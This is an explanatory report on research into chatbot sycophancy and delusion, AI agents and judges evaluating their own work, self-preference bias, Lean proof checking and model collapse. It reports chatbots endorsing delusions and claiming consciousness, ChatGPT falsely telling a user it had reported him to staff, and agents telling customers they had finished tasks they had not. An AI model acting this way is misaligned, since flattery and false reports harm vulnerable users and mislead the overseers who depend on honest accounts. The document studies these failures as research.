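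More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. About 21% implied that the chatbot had feelings or was conscious. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations in which either side expressed romantic interest went on for more than twice as long afterwards, though this may partly be because people who were already attached to their chatbot talked to it more.

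The chatbots were also unreliable when users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The researchers checked all 69 such messages by hand and found that the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of cases.

All 19 people were included because something had gone wrong, so the study can't show how common such conversations are or how often similar ones end harmlessly. It also can't show by itself that the chatbots influenced the users, since someone developing a delusion might write the same messages whatever the chatbot replied.

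Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, labelled each message in the same collection according to whether it endorsed a delusion. They found that 28.6% of the chatbots' messages did, compared with 15.3% of the users'. They then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model fitted the data clearly worse when they left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

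In the full model, users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. Over a whole conversation, the largest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This fits what happened with Brooks, because a fresh conversation removes those earlier messages. One participant in the collection got around this by pasting a description of the chatbot's personality into each new conversation.

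Mehta and colleagues do not claim this proves causation. A worsening illness, for example, could make a user's messages more delusional over time whatever the chatbot wrote. An experiment that deliberately encouraged some people's delusions would settle the question, but it would be unethical.

### Do newer models do better?

Researchers can instead give new models an old conversation and see how they continue it, as the Times did. For *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) created a conversation with an earlier version of ChatGPT in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. They then sent five models a set of worrying messages from Lee, such as one about his plan to stop taking his psychiatric medication. The models received these messages with none of the earlier conversation, with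 its first 50 turns, or with all 116. Raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored its risk from 0 to 3.

GPT-4o's average risk score was 0.77 with no earlier conversation and rose to 1.50 and then 2.12 as more was included. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier as the conversation grew. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was risky from the first message, with a score of 1.65, so starting a new conversation would have given little protection. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.26 and 0.12. They challenged Lee's beliefs and directed him to help more often when they had more of the conversation, which served as evidence that something was wrong.

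*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with real conversations, gave less reassuring results. It had newer models write the next reply for 589 passages from the transcripts of 18 affected users. In the original transcripts, 86% of the replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious. The figure was 16% for GPT-5.4, released in 2026, and 70% for a recent version of Grok. Every model showed some harmful behaviour.

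The drop from 86% to 16% exaggerates the progress, because the researchers picked passages where the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on these passages, which it had largely written itself, it scored 50%. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, scored 32%. So OpenAI's models got worse before they improved, and a fairer estimate of the progress since GPT-4o is the drop from 50% to 16%.

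GPT-5.4 also showed more delusional behaviour when the researchers gave it more of the earlier conversation, unlike GPT-5.2 in the test by Nicholls and colleagues. One possible reason is that Lee's story reached an obvious crisis, while real conversations can drift for hundreds of messages without one. The tests also used different models and scoring methods. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored the replies in *DelusionEval*, and some of the best results went to OpenAI's own models, so its labels deserve some caution. However, a small model from Alibaba also did very well at avoiding delusional behaviour.

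A chatbot can recognise a delusion and still not send the user elsewhere. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from an invented user who slowly becomes psychotic. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never treated the messages as a possible mental health problem. The two versions of GPT-5.1 treated them as one on days 7 and 14, but never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot. Instead, they offered comfort and information, which kept them as the user's main helper.

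Three Claude models from late 2025 identified the problem between days 3 and 6, and recommended stepping away from the chatbot on at least 23 of the 30 days, which gives the user a chance to hear from someone outside the conversation. But the researchers consider the earliest warning, from Claude Haiku 4.5, premature because the user had described only mild experiences by then. A chatbot that treats ordinary stress as an illness may put people off seeking help.

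Most of these tests use interfaces meant for software developers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the apps people use, which may add instructions and memories of earlier chats.

### What companies have changed

In August 2025, OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and released GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic. It later worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported a 65% to 80% reduction in inappropriate responses to users in distress. It retired GPT-4o in 2026. Anthropic has worked to make Claude assess users' theories critically and express concern when it detects mood shifts or grandiose ideas.

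Outside researchers' tests suggest that some of these changes worked. Luke Nicholls said in 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI had put real effort into the problem, but that pressure to release new models quickly leaves some companies little time for such testing.

Another approach is to give the chatbot a measurement from outside the conversation. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers scored how delusional the user's language was and gave the chatbot that score before each reply, which substantially weakened the escalation. This approach still relies on one piece of software to correct another, but the score doesn't depend on whether the chatbot questions what it has already said.

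Companies already have tools that could provide such a signal. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, applied the company's own classifiers to more than 200 messages from Brooks's conversation. Milton reports that the classifiers marked 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique. ChatGPT had no way to report itself to OpenAI's staff, but when Brooks demanded that it do so, it replied that it had and that someone was reviewing his case.

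Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025. He alleges that they designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic, and rushed GPT-4o to market without enough testing. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and promised further improvements, but had not filed a defence by March 2026. Brooks is seeking damages and an independent monitor to audit the company regularly.

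So far, evidence about the scale of the problem comes mainly from the companies' own figures. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 630,000 of 900 million people. Nicholls and colleagues warn that such estimates use broad definitions, and that some of these people would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot. Outside researchers can't check the figure because they see only the transcripts that people like Brooks choose to share.

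## AI agents that judge whether their own work succeeded

An AI agent often decides for itself whether its work has succeeded, and it may work for hours with nobody reading along. Allan Brooks, by contrast, read every reply he received and could show it to another chatbot.

An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or access to a company's database. The agent plans a step, carries it out, judges the result, and repeats until it judges the task done. Sometimes a second model acts as an AI judge, reading the record of what the agent did and said. AI companies also use such judges when testing and training their own models.

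Suppose a company asks an agent to get more visitors to sign up on its website. The agent rewrites the headline, finds the new version clearer and reports progress. But neither the agent nor a judge who reads its report has checked the website's records to see whether sign-ups increased.

### One agent, three evaluators

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (July 2026), Park and Choi studied this situation experimentally, using an agent that edited a website to increase sign-ups. A program simulated the visitors, and the number who signed up depended on four features of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, how much data the page loaded, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was. The agent couldn't access this program, and the researchers tested that barrier at the start of every run.

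In each cycle the agent made a change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes stayed on the site. Rejected ones were undone, and the agent learned of the rejection before its next attempt. The researchers kept the agent and the task the same and compared three evaluators:

- The agent itself, whose own claim of improvement was enough.
- A stronger model, which read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions.
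- The simulator's count, which accepted a change only if sign-ups rose.

Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but sign-ups did not rise in 30 of them (56%).

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that reduced sign-ups | Real improvements rejected | Average sign-ups, best point | Average sign-ups, end |
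|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 18 | 10 (56%) | 0 of 8 | 95 | 77 |
| The strong judge | 9 | 4 (44%) | 3 of 8 | 100 | 87 |
| The count of sign-ups | 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113 | 113 |

All three arrangements raised sign-ups from the starting level of about 33. Early improvements were easy to find, and the problems came later. In one run where the agent evaluated its own work, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three, which included a customer testimonial, lowered them to 91, but the agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

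The zeros in the last row follow from the evaluator's rule, which accepts only increases. The strong judge accepted four of the ten harmful changes and five of the eight helpful ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few cycles. Its reasons were sensible. For example, it approved a new banner with a list of benefits, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. The judge could have worked out the page's size from the files, but nothing in them showed how visitors would respond to it.

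A human expert might not have done better. Park and Choi cite research on web experiments, where about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible reportedly had no benefit or did harm.

The researchers then gave the same judge a task whose success it could see. The site had to meet five written requirements, such as an email field, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes. The agent was still poor at judging its own work, and half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing. So the strong judge could check carefully, but it had lacked the evidence to do so in the first task.

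In another variation, the researchers told the agent only whether each change had been accepted, not the number of sign-ups. It finished with 110 sign-ups on average instead of 113, so the gain from using the count seems to come from rejecting bad changes, not from what the agent learned by seeing the numbers.

The study is a small pilot with one agent, three runs per evaluator and no real users. The researchers also chose how the simulated visitors behaved, and the judge would have looked more accurate if testimonials had attracted them. The draft plan counted an accepted change as an error only if it had no effect. All three evaluators have zero errors by that definition, because every bad change they accepted did harm. Park and Choi disclose that they changed the definition, and the new one makes more sense, but they changed it after writing the plan.

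Success would also be harder to measure on a real website. Sign-ups take time to arrive and vary by chance, so a rule that accepts only increases would reject some good changes. The count may also be the wrong measure. At one point the agent removed the email confirmation step, and the judge objected that this would add unverified sign-ups. The count rose by 7, so the experiment recorded the objection as a mistake, though most website owners would probably agree with the judge.

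Park and Choi got the idea from a real web service whose agent ran for six weeks. The agent approved its own work in all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

### When an agent reports work it hasn't done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations handled by agents from eight model families. A database showed whether each agent had changed the booking or issued the refund. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those cases (36%) they told the customer that they had succeeded.

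Advani asked five models to pick out these false reports, using five sets of instructions. Their best AUROC, the ranking measure from the sepsis studies, was 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving them the full description of the agent's task didn't raise that best score. They tended to accept reports that ended with a confident statement, but false reports end that way too. Some of the judges, such as GPT-4o, were older than the agents they assessed, and current models may do better.

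A simple program that looked at which words appeared in the conversation reached 0.83. It didn't understand the task, but Advani had trained it with outside evidence, using conversations whose outcomes were known from the database.

False reports made up 45% of the failures with airline customers and 47% with shoppers, but only 3% with telephone customers. A plausible reason is that the simulated customer in the telephone tasks could check whether the problem was fixed, though Advani says it would take more settings of this kind to establish that.

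Judges that rely on screens have a similar weakness. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges of phone-operating agents miss successes that aren't visible on the screen, such as a changed internal setting, and accept failures when the final screen resembles the right one.

### Why models prefer their own answers

The judge in Park and Choi's experiment was a different model from the agent. When a model judges its own output, a further problem is self-preference, the tendency to score that output higher than its quality warrants.

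*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight recent models favor their own answers. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. The study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer, so that a model with excellent answers wouldn't look biased merely for ranking them highly.

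All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a bias of 0.97, but the other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0, so its bias could hardly have been larger. Two models from Alibaba, whose answers came last, also ranked themselves a little higher than the others did.

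Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't known which judges were right. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it and then give high marks to an answer that recommends it, even if the model has no bias toward its own work. Either way, the judge repeats the author's mistakes, so it doesn't provide an independent check.

Stricter criteria don't stop AI judges from favoring their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on requirements that a program can verify, such as writing a text without commas. Eleven of the 12 judges were more likely to pass a failed requirement when the output was their own, but the bias was statistically clear for only two of them. The bias was clearer when the judges had to predict whether computer code would pass a test. GPT-5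 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models, although it rarely made either mistake and 97% of its verdicts were correct.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspect that models' apparent favouritism towards their own answers is mostly uncertainty. Models tend to write wrong answers to questions they find hard. When they later judge answers to the same questions, they are partly guessing, and will sometimes choose their own wrong answer by chance. So the researchers also tested how often a judge chose another model's wrong answer. In a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% chance of being the better one and other models' wrong answers about 29%, so most of what looks like a strong bias also appeared when the answers were not its own.

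When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this comparison, uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Most of the models they tested were older or smaller than those in the medical study. Guessing also can't explain the largest biases in the medical study. A judge ranking eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own at 1.7.

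Self-preference may also come from writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style altogether by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored one another's choices without knowing who had made them. No self-preference remained once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score. This fits the idea that judges respond to familiar wording. Pombal and colleagues also found that the bias was related to how well a judge could recognise its own output.

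Chae and colleagues then added labels. A set of choices scored about 4.9 out of 7 when labeled "your own selection" and about 4.5 when attributed to another language model, regardless of who had actually chosen it. In the medical study, by contrast, revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The difference may come from the setting, since the judges in the medical study compared eight named answers side by side, while those in Chae's study saw one at a time. Hiding the author takes little effort and sometimes helps, but most of the bias in the medical study was present even when the judges saw no names.

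Using another model from the same company as the judge doesn't reliably avoid the bias either. Pombal and colleagues found the bias within model families, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour any model that behaves like them. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel of five judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

### Does a new session make a better reviewer?

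A new conversation helped Brooks, and developers can likewise open a new session and ask the same model to review an agent's finished work.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten computer programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, mostly about software. Each contained five planted errors. The same model looked for the errors under four conditions, three times each. Song scored the reviews with F1, which falls when the model misses errors or raises false alarms.

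| Review | What the model could see | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session | The finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| New session, with the request | The original request and the finished work | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

Reviews in a new session scored clearly higher than second reviews in the old one. The difference between reviews in a new session and single reviews in the old one was 1.5 points, which is well within chance. All of the scores were low. A typical review in a new session found between one and two of the five errors and reported three problems that weren't among the five.

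The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that the new session beat all the alternatives. Song later rechecked the records and found that the new session had come first in only one of the three runs. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review. Most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that created the results files, so it was impossible to confirm that they were the model's unedited output. With that run included, the new session would have had a significant advantage over every alternative.

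The language of the reviews may have affected even the result that held up. The work and the old session's reviews were in Korean, while the new sessions' reviews were in English. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared each finding with a Korean answer key, which could have lowered the English reviews' scores. Song also had no human reviewers for comparison, and planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes by itself.

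Song cites a study by Tsui in which 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from an outside source. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models revise their work ten times. The revisions changed less and less of the text, and the answers on the arithmetic and coding tasks became no more accurate.

### A better judge, a fresh judge or more evidence

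Song's experiment and Park and Choi's tested different remedies, and the insurance company described at the beginning could try any of them. It could use a more capable model, which is more likely to detect the complaint in the fourth paragraph of the email. It could have a fresh judge read the email without seeing the suggested label or the reasoning behind it. Or it could ask the customer whether they were complaining.

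A more capable judge is useful when it has the information it needs to decide. Park and Choi's strong judge made no mistakes on the written requirements. On the sign-up task, it blocked six harmful changes that the agent had approved, but it also blocked three changes that worked. A stricter judge would have let fewer harmful changes through and blocked more working ones.

A fresh judge works without the conversation that led to the mistake. The benefit in Song's data is modest and uncertain, though it may be larger after a conversation as long as Brooks's. Park and Choi's judge was a separate model that had taken no part in the editing, and it still couldn't predict how visitors would react.

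Only the count of sign-ups added new information. Measuring the outcome is therefore the most important of these remedies when the result lies outside the work itself, as with sales, patients or refunds. It is also usually the most expensive, and somebody still has to decide what to count, as the removed email confirmation shows.

Before publication, Song had the paper itself reviewed in new sessions. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that didn't match the tables. Another found that seven of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names. But the first published version still attributed figures to Tsui's study that the study doesn't contain. Song found that mistake later by checking every citation against its source.

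### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematics is the strongest case for letting AI systems work without a person judging each result. All the evidence for a theorem is in its proof, and a computer program can check the proof if someone writes it in a suitable language. Checking a proof this way resembles Park and Choi's task with the written requirements, except that a program applies fixed rules to judge the result.

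The best-known checker is Lean. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and the proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. The kernel, the part of Lean that does the final check, is small enough for people to examine closely. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, points out in *Lean* that a proof can also be exported and checked independently. De Moura gives the example of two mathematicians who solved a problem with a $1,000 prize and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof, which others can accept without trusting ChatGPT.

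The proof checker Lean meets the conditions for an independent check unusually well, because it doesn't learn from the AI's output or share its training, and confident wording doesn't affect it. It also relieves what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a bottleneck of trust, since no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on.

Without such a checker, AI mathematics has the same problem as other agents' work. For a challenge called First Proof, OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes a back-and-forth between ChatGPT and the model that wrote the proofs, partly to verify them. For some problems, people chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a proper evaluation.

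On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check. That leaves roughly 400 for human experts to check by reading. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

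The small share, three out of 722, includes only errors found within a day, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate. A reader can easily miss a plus sign that should be a minus in a long calculation, but Lean would reject a proof that depended on it.

A checker also makes the number of failed attempts less important. In August 2026, OpenAI had published ten results with Lean versions, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Readers need that number to judge how good the model is, but they can trust the ten theorems without it. If an AI judge had approved the proofs instead, the number of failures would also matter for deciding whether the theorems are true, because a judge that sometimes passes bad proofs will pass more of them the more it sees.

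### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant.

Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly writes the condition as "greater than 2 and less than 2". No number meets that condition, so the statement is vacuously true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof that is correct but provides no evidence for the conjecture.

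Real mistakes can be harder to see. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in code. Similarly, if someone had copied the sign error in the withdrawn manuscripts into the formal statement, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

The danger of proving the wrong statement is greatest when the same AI system translates the problem into formal language and proves it. If the system misunderstands the problem, both the statement and the proof will contain the misunderstanding, and the computer's check will still pass. Even so, a computer-checked proof is much easier to review than an unchecked one. A person who knows the subject has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which may take up a page or two, but can leave the hundreds of pages of proof to the computer.

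A proof checker can help verify that a result is correct, but not that it is new or gives proper credit to earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that mathematicians objected to OpenAI's academic conduct. One of them, Fournier-Facio, argued that the company should meet the same academic standards as human researchers. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and planned small updates in line with standard practice.

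### How many research agents have an outside check?

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. An agent that proposes a new material or a better way to train a model needs experiments to find out whether the idea works. Until then, it can only judge how promising the idea looks.

Even experts can misjudge research ideas that haven't been tested. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, describes a study in which specialists in language technology rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of other specialists, without knowing which were which. In a follow-up study, people carried out ideas from both sources, and the high novelty ratings predicted the results poorly.

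Ding and colleagues reviewed 24 systems that automate some or all of a research project, mostly in computing. The developers of 20 had released their code, but only nine systems came with the random seeds or logs that would help someone else repeat a run. Only nine had a reported method for checking whether an idea was new.

The researchers also identified nine systems that work in a closed loop, using the result of one step to decide on the next. They then looked at what decided whether a result was good:

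- In seven systems it was an internal score, a benchmark or an automated reviewer.
- In one, the developers said that the loop was closed, but the material they released didn't show how.
- In one, it was a measurement from outside the system.

The exception is CAMEO, a 2020 system that searches for new materials and predates today's language-model agents. None of the 22 more recent systems in the review had outside validation in its loop.

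These counts are approximate. A second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first about the level of autonomy for only five. The review treats theorem-proving systems separately, and many of those have an outside checker. A system's results can still be correct without a check.

The count also depends on a strict definition. Ding and colleagues don't count the ChatBattery system as a validated loop, even though its final candidate is made and tested in a laboratory. That outside check can show that the candidate fails, but only after the system has chosen every step of its search by its own judgement. In CAMEO, a physical measurement guides the choice of each new experiment, so the system can detect early that it is searching in the wrong place.

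## Models retrained on output they approved themselves

An AI system's mistakes can carry over to the next model, because its output may become that model's training data. The insurer deliberately retrains its AI on labels that the AI suggested. Developers of language models may train on model output without noticing, because they collect text and code from the internet, and earlier models wrote a growing share of both.

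### How AI output reaches the next training set

For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from a public archive of the web. They corrected for the software's errors, partly by testing it on pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or revised, up 8 percentage points a year. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones.

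Code takes a similar route. Programmers publish much of their work in online repositories, which AI developers collect for training. New code often enters a repository through a pull request, a proposed change that automatic tests and other programmers can check first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests in AI developers' public repositories by mid-2026. The real share must be higher, because many tools leave no trace. In repositories that stayed active throughout the study, the median share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell to 40%. AI systems now also review some pull requests, so one model's code can reach the next training set with only another model's approval.

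### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on model-made data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made it widely known. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that data, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting the original articles and produced some passages that the first model would never have written.

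Rare topics disappear first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model is trained only on 1,000 texts written by the previous model. The chance that none of these texts mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model never learns about the disease, and neither do its successors.

Keeping some of the original data helps a lot. When Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of it in every round, the models got only slightly worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew from round to round when the stories each model generated replaced the previous training data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, including the originals.

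The researchers also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model. When each round's output replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When the output is added to the earlier data, the nth round adds only 1/n² as much error as the first, so the total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in the experiment, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data even when models wrote it.

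*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared training sets of equal size, so model-made data replaced real data. Collapse generally persisted unless the model-made share shrank towards zero, and it could be worse in larger models. The outlook for real models therefore depends partly on whether AI text adds to the human text developers use or replaces it. It also depends on filtering, since these experiments used everything the models produced, whereas developers usually try to remove the bad parts.

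### Five rounds of writing, filtering and retraining

In June 2026, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared ways of filtering. (This is a different Song from the author of *Cross-Context Review*.) They used four models that write computer code, with between 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That is small by current standards. Each model went through five rounds of the same loop:

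1. The model writes programs in response to a fixed set of prompts.
2. A filter selects 5,000 of them.
3. The researchers retrain the model on these 5,000 programs.
4. The retrained model writes the programs for the next round.

They ran the loop with five filters:

- **No filter:** every program goes into the training set.
- **Compiling:** a program must get through Python's compiler, which checks that it follows the grammar of the programming language.
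- **Length and repetition:** a program must be long enough and not too repetitive.
- **Own likelihood:** the model writes 20,000 programs, and the filter keeps the quarter that the model itself finds most predictable.
- **Own verdict:** the model writes 20,000 programs and rates each as "good" or "bad". The filter keeps the quarter with the strongest lean towards "good".

The compile check and the length rule are outside checks because they stay the same when the model changes. The researchers use them to represent the checks in a pull request, though no person reviewed any code.

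### Why a self-filter can turn into no filter

A filter changes what the next model learns by changing the mix of programs. If p(c) is the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) is the probability that the filter accepts it, then the share of c among the accepted programs is:

q(c) = p(c) × r(c) / Z

Z is the filter's overall acceptance rate, which is p(c) × r(c) added up over all programs.

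Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time, and a good filter accepts 90% of the correct programs and 10% of the faulty ones. Then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 79% of the accepted programs are correct, and the next model learns from better code than the last one wrote. If the filter instead accepts 90% of both kinds, 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63) = 30% of the accepted programs are correct, the same as without a filter.

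The same is true for any constant. If r(c) has the same value for everything the model writes, Z has that value too, the two cancel, and q(c) = p(c), whether the filter is lenient or strict. Keeping only the best-scoring quarter doesn't help either, because when all the scores are equal, the choice of quarter is arbitrary.

Song and colleagues argue that self-filters drift towards this point. Retraining makes a model's code more uniform, so its scores have fewer differences to reflect, and the model's preference for its own style raises those scores. The likelihood filter shows some sign of this. It passed 16.7% of the code from SantaCoder, the smallest model, in the first round and 23.5% in the fifth, while the model's code got worse. For another model, StarCoder2, the share hardly changed.

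### Every model got worse

The researchers tested the models on two main sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved in a single attempt, before the first round and after the fifth.

| Model and test | Start | No filter | Compiling | Length and repetition | Own likelihood | Own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | **10.4** |
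| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 | **12.2** |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | **12.2** |
| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | **17.1** | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | **6.9** | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 49.2 | **17.2** | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | **12.7** | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
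| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 38.8 | **21.4** | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

Every model's score fell under every filter, usually by more than half. On HumanEval+, filtering by the model's own verdict gave the highest final score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, neither self-filter gave the highest final score for any model, and using no filter did so for two.

The compiler did improve the training data. In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, 89.8% of the code used for retraining ran when the compiler filtered it, compared with 33.4% with no filter. When the model filtered its own code, keeping the quarter it rated highest, 32.0% ran. By then, the model's ratings seem to have contained no useful information about whether the code would run.

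These percentages are probably too high. In a related test of 500 programs, the researchers also counted programs as passing if they stopped only because a software library was missing. Between 4% and 12% ran without any error.

The self-filter's three wins on HumanEval+ are also less impressive than they look. Its margin over the next best filter was only three or four of the test's 164 problems. The results come from single runs, and scores varied widely between rounds. When SantaCoder was its own filter, it solved 6.1% of the problems after the fourth round and 10.4% after the fifth.

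Another experiment suggests how much chance affected the results. The researchers introduced random errors into the decisions of Qwen2.5-Coder's compiling filter. When 5% of the decisions were wrong, the model kept only 4% of its original score on HumanEval, an easier version of the test. When 20% were wrong, it kept 26%, slightly more than the 23% it kept with a working filter. These data are too noisy to rank the filters, but the decline in scores is much larger than the noise.

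### What the outside filters didn't check

Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs outside verification. Their experiment doesn't show that such verification is enough, because the models with outside filters also declined.

A likely reason is that these filters, though independent of the model, didn't test whether the code gave correct answers. A program that should return the larger of two numbers but returns the smaller one still compiles, and it can be long enough and free of repetition. The benchmarks score code by running it on examples with known answers, which none of the filters did. The insurer would have the same problem if it checked its complaint labels with a spelling program.

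Outside checks that test for correct answers have a much better record. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, and training reinforces the attempts that reach the known answer or produce working code. The model learns from its own output, but an outside check determines which output is good. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this method has been central to recent progress in mathematics and coding, including in leading models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5.

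They then studied what happens when a model's reward comes from its own confidence or from a majority vote among its own answers. With every such method, performance rose at first and later fell. They proved that this training makes a model surer of the answers it already preferred, so it helps if those answers are mostly right and harms otherwise. How soon the decline came depended mainly on the model's starting point, and tuning the method made little difference. Training on small data sets avoided the decline.

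He and colleagues also tried tasks in which an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a number, where multiplying the factors checks the answer. Early results showed steady improvement without the later fall. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) likewise cites experiments in which a verified selection of model-made data was better for training than the unfiltered data, and in some cases than the full set of human-written data.

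But even a knowledgeable checker limits how much retraining can improve a model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained a model on 500 images of handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own images. The images degraded badly without a filter, but when a filter rejected poor ones, they ended up looking about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

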